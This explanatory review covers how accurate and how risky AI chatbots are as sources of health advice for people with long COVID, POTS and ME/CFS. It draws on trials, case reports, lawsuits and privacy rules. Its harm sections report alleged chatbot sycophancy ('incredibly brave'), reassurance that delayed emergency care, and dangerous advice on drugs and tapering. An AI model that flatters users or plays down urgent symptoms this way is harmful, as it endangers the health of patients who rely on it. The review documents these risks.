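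The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right place to seek care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right place to seek care in fewer than 44.2%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right care, working alone |
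|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users did, but it was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named conditions correctly 34% of the time, the control group did so about 48% of the time. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which understates the difference in naming conditions.

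In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Gezzer Ortega, a surgeon at Harvard Medical School, calls the problem a communication gap, not a knowledge gap. That fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits those for choosing care less well, because the models were wrong in more than 40% of cases even when they had every detail.

### Where the information went missing

The drop from the models' 95% to the users' 34% had two sources. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, which accounts for roughly 26 percentage points. Another 34 or so points came from conversations in which the chatbot named a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

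Incomplete descriptions explain much of the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

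Doctors are trained to draw out the details of a patient's case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the orderly case that most AI tests start from.

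Some of the mistakes came from the models. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces messages in which two participants described the same headache to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other added that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room. The first participant had left out the sudden onset, which is an important clue to bleeding around the brain. But a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the first message was enough to justify urgent care.

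Participants also chose poorly among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person; one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some symptoms and used them later to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a clever check if the missing symptoms aren't urgent.

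Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores. So researchers can't learn how people would do with a newer chatbot just by having two models talk to each other.

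### What carries over to chronic illness

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the ChatGPT model in the study. A company spokesperson told The New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that current models make far fewer mistakes and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The second figure is hard to interpret without the original rate, which could have risen from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

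Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health team, objected that the design didn't match how people actually use chatbots, according to The New York Times. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, made a similar point about the invented scenarios. This mismatch matters because a participant earning £2.25 has little reason to keep asking questions, and can't answer the chatbot's questions about symptoms the scenario doesn't mention. Someone who is really ill has more reason to continue and knows their own symptoms, but may be frightened, exhausted or struggling with brain fog.

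The scenarios were also mostly about common conditions that needed a quick decision. A person with long COVID more often wants to know which of several poorly tested treatments to try. A better chatbot could ask for the missing symptoms, but the patient would still have to choose from its suggestions. The Oxford participants chose poorly even though each scenario had an agreed answer.

Years of illness should help people describe their symptoms to a chatbot. A person who has had POTS for five years knows to mention that the dizziness starts on standing, and can often supply heart rates. Experience also helps people reject some bad suggestions, as Deborah Holcomb did when ChatGPT recommended regular exercise for her ME/CFS. Caroline Gamwell, who spotted the implausible diagnoses on her list, had professional training as well as years of pain.

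Patients' experience of illness can also narrow the questions they ask. Several Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could suggest. A patient who is convinced that mast cells cause all their symptoms might ask "Could this be MCAS?" and omit the symptom that doesn't fit, or might report new chest pain as a POTS flare. Repeating other people's explanations can have a similar effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the model without human users, found that the model's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms. People who have often been told they are just anxious may well repeat this to a chatbot.

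Experience with an illness probably helps patients most when their symptoms are familiar and does the most harm when a new one appears, but these experiments didn't compare experienced patients with newly ill ones. Researchers could ask patients to describe a new symptom to a chatbot twice, once as they normally would and once without naming any diagnosis or theory, and compare its suggestions.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

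If users leave out important details, the chatbot could interview them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who had symptoms of their own. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions that doctors learn (such as when a symptom started and what makes it worse) or questions the chatbot chose.

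The versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the one the person had received from a healthcare provider. The list was correct in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. One version limited the interview to six exchanges, which many people who get PEM from mental effort could probably manage, perhaps with breaks.

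Breda and colleagues also gave the conversations to doctors, whose lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot's. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the doctors had to work from the chatbot's interview and couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone.

This experiment is much closer to real use than the Oxford one, but it doesn't show whether users picked the right diagnosis from the list. It also had no group without AI. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis from a provider, and the researchers had to accept that diagnosis as the correct answer. They acknowledge that chronic illnesses are often misdiagnosed. A provider might tell someone who has long been seeking a POTS diagnosis that they have anxiety, and a chatbot that suggested POTS would then be marked wrong.

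People also seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 US adults discuss a health question of their own with two Google chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other had extra training to ask about the user's situation. Participants found the second one more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. Sayres and colleagues measured participants' impressions but not the chatbots' accuracy.

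### Preparing for an appointment

Three experiments tested chatbots that people used before seeing a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to what patients do at home. It compared a plain chatbot with one that guided people through their history, what to expect at the visit, general information and a list of questions to ask, and then wrote a summary. Both used the same Google model. The analysis covers 802 US adults who used one or the other between November 2025 and May 2026.

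Of those who answered a survey straight afterwards, 73.8% of the guided group felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of the plain chatbot group. Confidence in knowing what to ask was also higher (81.4% against 67.1%). Doctors who didn't know the study's design judged 67.2% of the guided conversations comprehensive throughout, against 50.6% of the others, and found no significant difference in safety. However, patients' ratings of a conversation had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings, so a patient can feel well prepared with a poor list of questions.

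Only 95 people answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, and 59 of them had seen a clinician, so there is little data on the visits themselves. About 72% of the 46 people in the guided group and 69% of the 13 in the plain chatbot group had raised the topics they prepared, but the groups are too small to compare reliably. The study again had no group without AI, so the results support guided preparation over an unguided chat but not over a handwritten list. It also excluded people with known mental health disorders, which could rule out people with POTS whose doctors had diagnosed anxiety.

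In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) also sent the conversation to the patient's doctor. At a clinic in Boston, 98 patients with an urgent care appointment first talked to AMIE, a Google system that takes a history and suggests diagnoses. A supervising doctor watched each conversation and could stop it. None had to be stopped, but supervisors stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, or as many as six times according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

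AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched in 56%. Other doctors rated its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The 90% figure probably overstates AMIE's accuracy somewhat, because the clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. AMIE's suggestions could therefore have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers used to score them.

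Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group, and they enrolled only people with a single main complaint, so a person with POTS, MCAS and migraines would have to choose one. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance before the visit to look at the transcript they had been sent.

Only one of the three experiments included a group that used no AI. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to a chatbot, the same chatbot with help from staff, or no chatbot before they saw a specialist. The chatbot took a patient's history in about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the doctor.

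Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used only the chatbot beforehand and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Patients who had used it rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5, against 3.44), and doctors found the chatbot's reports much more useful than the usual ones (3.69 against 1.73). The usual reports listed only the patient's age and sex, so they were easy to improve on. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

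In this trial, participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors who didn't take part. Seeing more patients helps a crowded hospital, but a patient with a ten-year history and seven specialists would probably rather use the time saved by a shorter visit to ask more questions. The trial's main outcomes did not include changes in patients' health.

### The missing trial

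To find out whether using AI to research treatments helps people with long COVID or POTS, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them an AI tool and follow everyone's health for long enough to see a difference. Much of the existing research is far more limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments on trust in AI advice about symptoms mostly measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

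Larger trials have measured patients' health when clinicians used the AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Two weeks is too short to judge the effect on an illness whose relapses can last longer than that.

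A long COVID trial of a different kind of app offers a better model. *A digital platform with activity tracking for energy management support* reports on 250 adults assigned to use either an app called Pace Me or a version that only recorded data. Pace Me used an activity tracker to warn people when they had used 50%, 75% and 100% of their daily activity allowance. After six months, scores on the main measure, a questionnaire about post-exertional malaise (PEM), had fallen from 48 to 46 with Pace Me and from 47 to 44 with the recording-only version. Pace Me made no detectable difference. The final analysis included only 161 of the 250 people, which shows how many participants a trial in this group can lose.

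A control group is essential. In *Evaluation of Interventions for Cognitive Symptoms in Long COVID*, a RECOVER trial with 328 adults, every group improved by about half a point on a five-point scale, including people who did ordinary puzzles and games.

An AI trial would need to measure at least four things over about a year:

- function, meaning how long people can be upright, whether they can work or study, and how often they get PEM;
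- harm, including relapses, drug reactions, emergency visits and diagnoses that came late, counted in the same way in both groups;
- cost, including tests, supplements and appointments, and the hours of scarce energy that patients spend on research;
- quality of care, judged by clinicians who don't know who had the tool, for example whether anyone did a standing test or asked about PEM before recommending exercise.

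The control group is also the hardest part to design. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* notes that many trials compare an engaging chatbot with a minimal alternative, which can make the chatbot seem more effective than it is. A fairer comparison would give the control group guidelines, plain summaries and as many check-ins as the chatbot group. But researchers could hardly stop participants from using ChatGPT for a year. If half the control group used a chatbot that worked as well as the trial's tool, a true benefit of 6 points would appear as a difference of only 3. The trial could still show whether offering people a specialised tool adds anything to what they already do.

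The trial would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest improvement in function (0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people). If it lost participants at the same rate as Pace Me, it would need about 270 per group. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many people. Detecting a doubling of serious harm from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 people per group, so a trial of a few hundred could find a benefit and still miss an important danger.

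Researchers would also have to decide how closely to supervise. Having a doctor watch every conversation, as in Boston, would protect participants but wouldn't show what happens when people use the tool alone. Checking a sample of conversations, with an independent board that could stop the trial, seems a reasonable compromise. The software would also keep changing. The Oxford results appeared sixteen months after the last participant had finished, so a year-long trial that froze its model at the start would probably report on a model that few people still used. It would be better to let the tool update and record which version each person used.

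People who are still looking for a diagnosis would need a separate trial, because the main outcome would be how long it took them to get the right one. In the Australian registry, even patients diagnosed since 2019 had waited 1.6 years on average, so many participants would probably still be undiagnosed when a one-year trial ended.

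## Reported injuries, losses and privacy risks

One man poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame the chatbot for other injuries. These cases provide little evidence of how often AI advice harms people with long COVID, POTS or related illnesses, and most of the harms that worry doctors and patients don't appear in any published case.

### The bromide case

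*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no medical or psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

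A blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results didn't fit. Bromide can cause a falsely high reading on the usual chloride test, so after talking to poison control the doctors suspected bromide poisoning. It was common a century ago, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. A dedicated test found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, when the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3 mg.

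As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, where doctors gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug. Two weeks after he went home, he was stable without medication.

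The doctors confirmed the poisoning but never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading in it that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. Based on the dates, they believe he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

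Later accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap. It also says the doctors' test question was about diet, but the question in the original report doesn't mention diet. This matters because bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry but a dangerous one to a question about food.

Current chatbots seem to avoid this mistake. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question and five common health questions to four of them in October 2026. None repeated the bromide error. Illingworth thought the answers were good but found omissions that a reader wouldn't notice. Nobody knows exactly what the man typed, so the retest could only approximate his question.

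The man didn't have a chronic illness, but many people who do will recognise his reasoning. He found a gap in the published advice and tried to fill it by experimenting on himself. Other case reports are less relevant here. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), for example, describe a person who developed psychosis while using a chatbot, which is a different problem from bad treatment advice.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

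The lawsuit closest to this subject involves a supposed diagnosis of dysautonomia. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His lawyers filed his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and he would have to prove them in court. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

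Winters became ill in 2022, and he says doctors largely dismissed his symptoms until 2024, when they diagnosed a gut disorder and chronic inflammation of the prostate. He asked ChatGPT-4o about both conditions. Early answers included reminders to consult a healthcare provider, but he alleges that these disappeared as he used it more.

In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and judged him stable. He then spent weeks mostly in a recliner. According to the complaint, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, encouraged him to keep still, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 12 or 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it replied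 that this was very likely a minor part of his gut and pelvic problems. Hours later an ambulance took him to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs.

The complaint also quotes his hospital records, which are better evidence than his lawyers' description of the chatbot. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." His doctors concluded that lack of movement had led to the clots, and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms.

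If immobility caused the clots, advice to stay in the recliner may have contributed to them. If small clots were already making him dizzy in early June, they formed before his time in the recliner, the harm came from the weeks of delay, and the emergency crew missed them too. Both explanations could be partly true. The advice as a whole is also hard to judge because his lawyers chose their quotations from several hundred messages.

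At least three other lawsuits make similar claims:

- A family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day their son overdosed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers that case.
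- A man alleges that ChatGPT's advice on treating his mental health problems led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

### Why these cases can't give a rate

Like patients' success stories, case reports show what can happen but not how often. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, there would be about 300 cases a week. The few public cases are consistent with that rate or a much lower one.

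The cases that become public are also unusual. The bromide poisoning was discovered because a laboratory result made no sense and the patient eventually mentioned ChatGPT. If someone with ME/CFS follows a chatbot's exercise plan and then spends a month in bed, the case will probably go unreported, because relapses are common in ME/CFS, no blood test shows what triggered one, and the doctor may never ask about chatbots. The most common harm could therefore be missing from published reports.

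### How wrong advice could hurt this group

**Relapse after exertion.** This risk is inferred from patients' reports of relapse after graded exercise that clinicians recommended. The same advice could do the same damage when it comes from a chatbot, though there seems to be no published case of this. ChatGPT suggested regular exercise to Deborah Holcomb, who has ME/CFS, but she knew not to follow the advice.

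Too much rest can also be dangerous. A chatbot that accounts for PEM could recommend too much pacing, or recommend it to someone who doesn't have PEM. Long periods without moving raise the risk of blood clots, whatever turns out to have happened to Winters.

**Drug interactions.** There are allegations but no confirmed cases in this group. Winters alleges that ChatGPT approved taking the antidepressants Lexapro (escitalopram) and nortriptyline together, with little warning about side effects and no suggestion that he ask a pharmacist. He blames his clots on immobility and delay, not on these drugs. Doctors sometimes prescribe the pair, but escitalopram can raise blood levels of nortriptyline, and nortriptyline can speed up the heart, which is a particular problem in POTS.

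Some drug combinations are more clearly unsafe. A person who takes ivabradine for POTS should not take Paxlovid with it if they catch COVID-19 again, because one of Paxlovid's ingredients slows the body's removal of ivabradine. If the patient asked about only one of the drugs, a chatbot could describe it accurately and never mention the interaction. Nisha Viswanathan, the UCLA long COVID specialist, told The Sick Times that users should watch for interactions in particular.

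A treatable disease can be mistaken for part of the illness a patient already has. Winters's case would be an example if his account is right. Dizziness, a racing heart and breathlessness can all come from POTS or from a clot in the lungs. Once a conversation has settled on dysautonomia, each new symptom can look like more of it. Doctors make the same mistake when they attribute symptoms to anxiety, but they can examine the patient's leg or order a scan.

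The Winters lawsuit also alleges **delayed emergency care**, and there is some experimental evidence for it. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies in the test with written cases. No patients took part, and OpenAI has since updated its models. In its July 2026 announcement, *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it was still working on its models' ability to recognise when someone may need professional care.

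For people with long COVID or POTS, the danger of relying on a chatbot is probably greatest when they have a new symptom. Many have gone to an emergency department with palpitations or chest pain before, and come home with normal results and a suggestion that they were anxious. They already half believe that the new symptom is just another flare, and a chatbot that agrees can reinforce that belief.

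**Money spent on unproven therapies.** This risk is also inferred, at least for AI. Viswanathan worries that a chatbot could push very sick people with little money towards expensive, unproven treatments, and that they could spend thousands of dollars of savings without getting better. RTHM's clinic charges $1,000 a month for at least three months, plus a $1,500 joining fee, so patients pay at least $4,500. There is no evidence that the company's assistant steers people to the clinic.

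### What people did before chatbots

People with long COVID were treating themselves long before ChatGPT was released. *Self-management of long COVID symptoms* (Guan, Turner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 193 people in the UK in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The published list of influences on people's choices doesn't include chatbots, so the survey reasonably represents self-treatment without AI.

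Nearly nine in ten of those who answered the question had used vitamins, minerals or herbal remedies, and 74% had used painkillers. Forty-two percent had taken more than the recommended dose of something, or 20% when vitamins, minerals and herbal remedies are excluded. Too much vitamin D can cause fatigue, weakness and nausea, which a person with long COVID could easily mistake for the illness. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

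The survey also asked about other therapies, including physiotherapy, yoga, acupuncture, homeopathy and hyperbaric oxygen. Of the 168 people who completed that part, 124 had tried at least one. Of those, 78 had paid, and half of the 78 had spent more than £503. The highest total was £17,080. Including the 46 who paid nothing, the typical user spent a little under £200. These totals don't cover supplements or medicines, and Guan and colleagues capped a few implausibly high prices at £200 a session.

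Online long COVID groups influenced more people's choices of medicines and supplements (41%) than doctors did (30%). Only 5% mentioned pharmacists, who are well placed to spot harmful combinations. One participant found it hard to work out what to take and how to experiment safely, and wished there were "some guidance."

An article in The Conversation describes members, doctors and drug company representatives promoting untested treatments in online groups, and sellers using the groups to find customers for supplements and ozone therapy. Some groups were still recommending ivermectin after researchers had discredited it as a COVID treatment.

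A chatbot could reduce the harm from self-treatment by warning someone that their vitamin D dose is too high, or increase it by giving them a persuasive reason to take more. Nobody yet knows which happens more often. Guan and colleagues did not systematically record side effects, so the rate of harm from self-treatment without AI is also unknown.

### The cost of doing nothing

Avoiding AI also has risks. While people with POTS wait years for a diagnosis, some take drugs for the wrong illness, and others presumably go without salt, compression garments or heart rate drugs that might help. Clinicians' errors in this field are better documented than chatbots', but researchers have had decades longer to document them.

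The risks and benefits of using a chatbot should be judged against what the patient would do otherwise. Someone facing a two-year wait for a specialist may otherwise have only a Facebook group or nothing. If the chatbot suggests asking a family doctor for a ten-minute standing test, the possible benefit is large and the risk is close to zero. Someone with new chest pain or a swollen leg can usually get to an emergency department the same day, so a chatbot adds little and could do a lot of harm by reassuring them. The case for using AI is strongest where good care is out of reach and the next step is low-risk and reversible. It is weaker for a step like stopping an anti-seizure drug, where a mistake can cause serious harm and be hard to reverse.

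### What happens to uploaded records

Patients who want advice that fits their case often upload their medical records. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but generally not companies that run consumer chatbots. If a patient downloads her tilt table results from a clinic and uploads them to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not OpenAI's.

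The US has no general privacy law, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Each company largely sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but its power to do so depends on what the company promised.

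OpenAI does not describe its health feature as HIPAA compliant, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). The two companies with long COVID assistants do claim to meet HIPAA standards, The Sick Times reported in December 2025. Jennifer Curtin of RTHM says its assistant complies with HIPAA even though it doesn't provide care directly and is separate from the company's telehealth service. TurnTo is based in Australia and provides no care, so HIPAA doesn't apply to it, but its founder says it upholds HIPAA and European standards.

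Both companies say they don't share identifiable, sensitive data outside their platforms. But TurnTo disclosed on its website that it may share personal information with commercial partners if users agree to hear from them, and that some personal and sensitive data may go into research datasets. The founder said advertisers can't see users' chats.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the feature's launch in January 2026 as a separate area of the app. In July, OpenAI opened it to many more people and moved it into ordinary conversations, as eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reports.

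| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | A small group from a waiting list, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Logged-in US adults, including those on the free plan |
| Where ChatGPT could use connected records | A separate health area | Everyday chats as well |
| Chats that OpenAI promised not to train its models on | All chats in the health area | Chats that use connected medical records or Apple Health data |

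The last row may surprise people. Someone who types "I have POTS and take propranolol" into a chat that doesn't use connected records now gets only the ordinary protection. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* explains that OpenAI may train on such a chat, depending on a setting the user can change. OpenAI also promises not to use connected records, or chats that draw on them, to target advertising.

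Health details can also resurface in later chats. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT's memory feature had stored a profile of Winters that included his "complex health challenges" and religious beliefs, and he had never changed the default settings. With memory, a patient with brain fog doesn't have to repeat her history, but a wrong diagnosis can also carry over into later conversations.

There seems to be no documented case of a leak from one of these assistants harming someone with long COVID or POTS. The risk is inferred from weak security and vague policies elsewhere. A leak may harm people with a contested illness more than most, because an employer or disability insurer who doubts their symptoms could use a careless message against them.

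### Company terms and medical device law

An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out to Live Science, for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, that the company's service terms say its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Since a revision in October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has also ruled out personal medical advice without a licensed professional. The Sick Times describes the revision as a clarification, but Tech Justice Law calls it a fundamental shift because the earlier policy had only stopped users from giving such advice to other people.

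In either case, the terms don't fit the product well. OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their lab results, and a person who can't find a doctor has no licensed professional to involve. The terms may help the company in court but probably do little to change what patients ask.

Regulators decide whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that only provides general information is not a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions, as long as they can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. UK and EU rules also depend on the maker's intended purpose.

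A chatbot that explains what ivabradine does therefore counts as a source of information. One that reads a patient's records and tells her to start taking the drug looks much more like a medical device, even if its terms of use call the answer educational. In the US, those terms don't decide the question, because the FDA can also consider how the company designs and advertises its product.

Winters's lawsuit doesn't depend on the FDA. He argues that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence. He also argues that it was a defective product and that its label, a short reminder that it can make mistakes, was an inadequate warning. He wants damages and a court order requiring better safeguards. If he won, OpenAI could be liable for ChatGPT's advice even though it tells people in its terms not to rely on it.

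## Why clinicians doubt AI research brought by patients, and how they respond

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that, according to ChatGPT, she has POTS and ivabradine would help. The doctor may doubt that she has POTS, that ivabradine would help her, or that ChatGPT is a good source for either claim. A standing test can help settle the first doubt and drug trials the second, while checking the papers behind ChatGPT's answer can show whether it reported them correctly. If the doctor only says that chatbots are unreliable, a patient whose symptoms other doctors have blamed on anxiety may conclude that this one doesn't believe she is ill either.

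### Doubt about the diagnosis

Doctors have good reason to question a diagnosis a patient brings them. Dizziness, exhaustion and a racing heart have many causes, and settling on the wrong one can leave a dangerous disease untreated. Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, had blood clots in both lungs.

Even when a doctor suspects POTS, the patient often doesn't meet the criteria. For *One or many labels?* (2024), Knoop, Jones and colleagues interviewed 15 people before their first appointment at a specialist NHS clinic and again six months later. By then, four had a definite diagnosis of POTS. Seven had symptoms on standing but their heart rate didn't rise quite enough to meet the criteria, three were still having tests, and one had a different diagnosis. People who don't meet the criteria can still be ill, and the clinic would have treated the seven in much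 the same way if they had met them. The clinic may also have missed some cases, because the heart's response to standing varies over the day and the clinic tested people whenever it had a free appointment.

Many participants, including some with a firm diagnosis, kept looking for explanations after the appointment. One was hugely relieved to learn she had POTS and then wanted an assessment for ADHD. Another said every blood test seemed to find a new problem. Knoop and colleagues suggest that the search may get more complicated as diagnoses accumulate. Treatments can also conflict. One participant needed to drink a lot of fluids for her heart rate, but this made her bladder problem worse. The interviews predate ChatGPT, but a chatbot could prolong such a search because it can always suggest another diagnosis.

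Some clinicians worry about overdiagnosis, or giving people diagnoses that don't help them. Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT in your clinic* (2025), a blog post, gives the example of patients with occasional vertigo who ask for a tilt table test, which it says is often inappropriate. A clinician in the post describes explaining false positives and the risks of needless tests to people who feel ill and want an answer, and says, "At worst, I sound dismissive."

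A calculation with invented numbers supports this worry. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of people with POTS and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 1,000 people go to a specialist clinic and half of them have POTS, the test flags 450 who have it and 50 who don't, so one positive result in ten is wrong. If 1,000 dizzy people take the same test because a chatbot suggested it, and only 50 have POTS, the test flags 45 who have it and 95 who don't, so about two-thirds of the positive results are wrong. A careful doctor would catch many of these errors by checking how long the symptoms had lasted and looking for other causes.

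Chatbots seem to favour testing. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. When the chatbot mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without caution 94.5% of the time. The researchers then sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions.

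Patients can reply that missed diagnoses are much better documented than overdiagnosis, as with the long waits in the Australian registry. But the registry includes only people who turned out to have POTS, so it can't show how many others wrongly believe they have it. Doctors could be missing the illness in some people and diagnosing it too readily in others.

A diagnosis can also help when it brings no cure. The participant who later wanted an ADHD assessment had felt like a fraud before her appointment, and afterwards she stopped blaming herself for being lazy. Another, who had no diagnosis, wanted one to explain her sick days at work. A third tried to recover by exercising, crashed repeatedly, and changed approach only as a diagnosis came closer.

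### What doctors lose by not believing patients

Patients' strongest complaint is about epistemic injustice, which means giving someone less credit as a source of knowledge than they deserve. Ammari (2026), in *Patient-Made Knowledge Networks*, studied it in 2.8 million tweets about long COVID from May 2020 to June 2022. Most were retweets. Software sorted the original tweets of about 65,000 users into topics, and two people read samples totalling 5,100 tweets. Ammari describes three forms of injustice:

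- **Testimonial injustice** occurs when doctors discount a patient's account. One user wrote that a doctor had taken normal blood tests to mean the symptoms were imaginary, although walking to the bathroom meant resting for hours.
- **Hermeneutical injustice** occurs when people lack shared words for what is happening to them. Patients partly solved this problem themselves by coining the name "long COVID".
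- **Institutional injustice** comes from rules that don't fit the illness. Some patients could not get disability benefits because they had caught the virus before tests were widely available and couldn't prove it.

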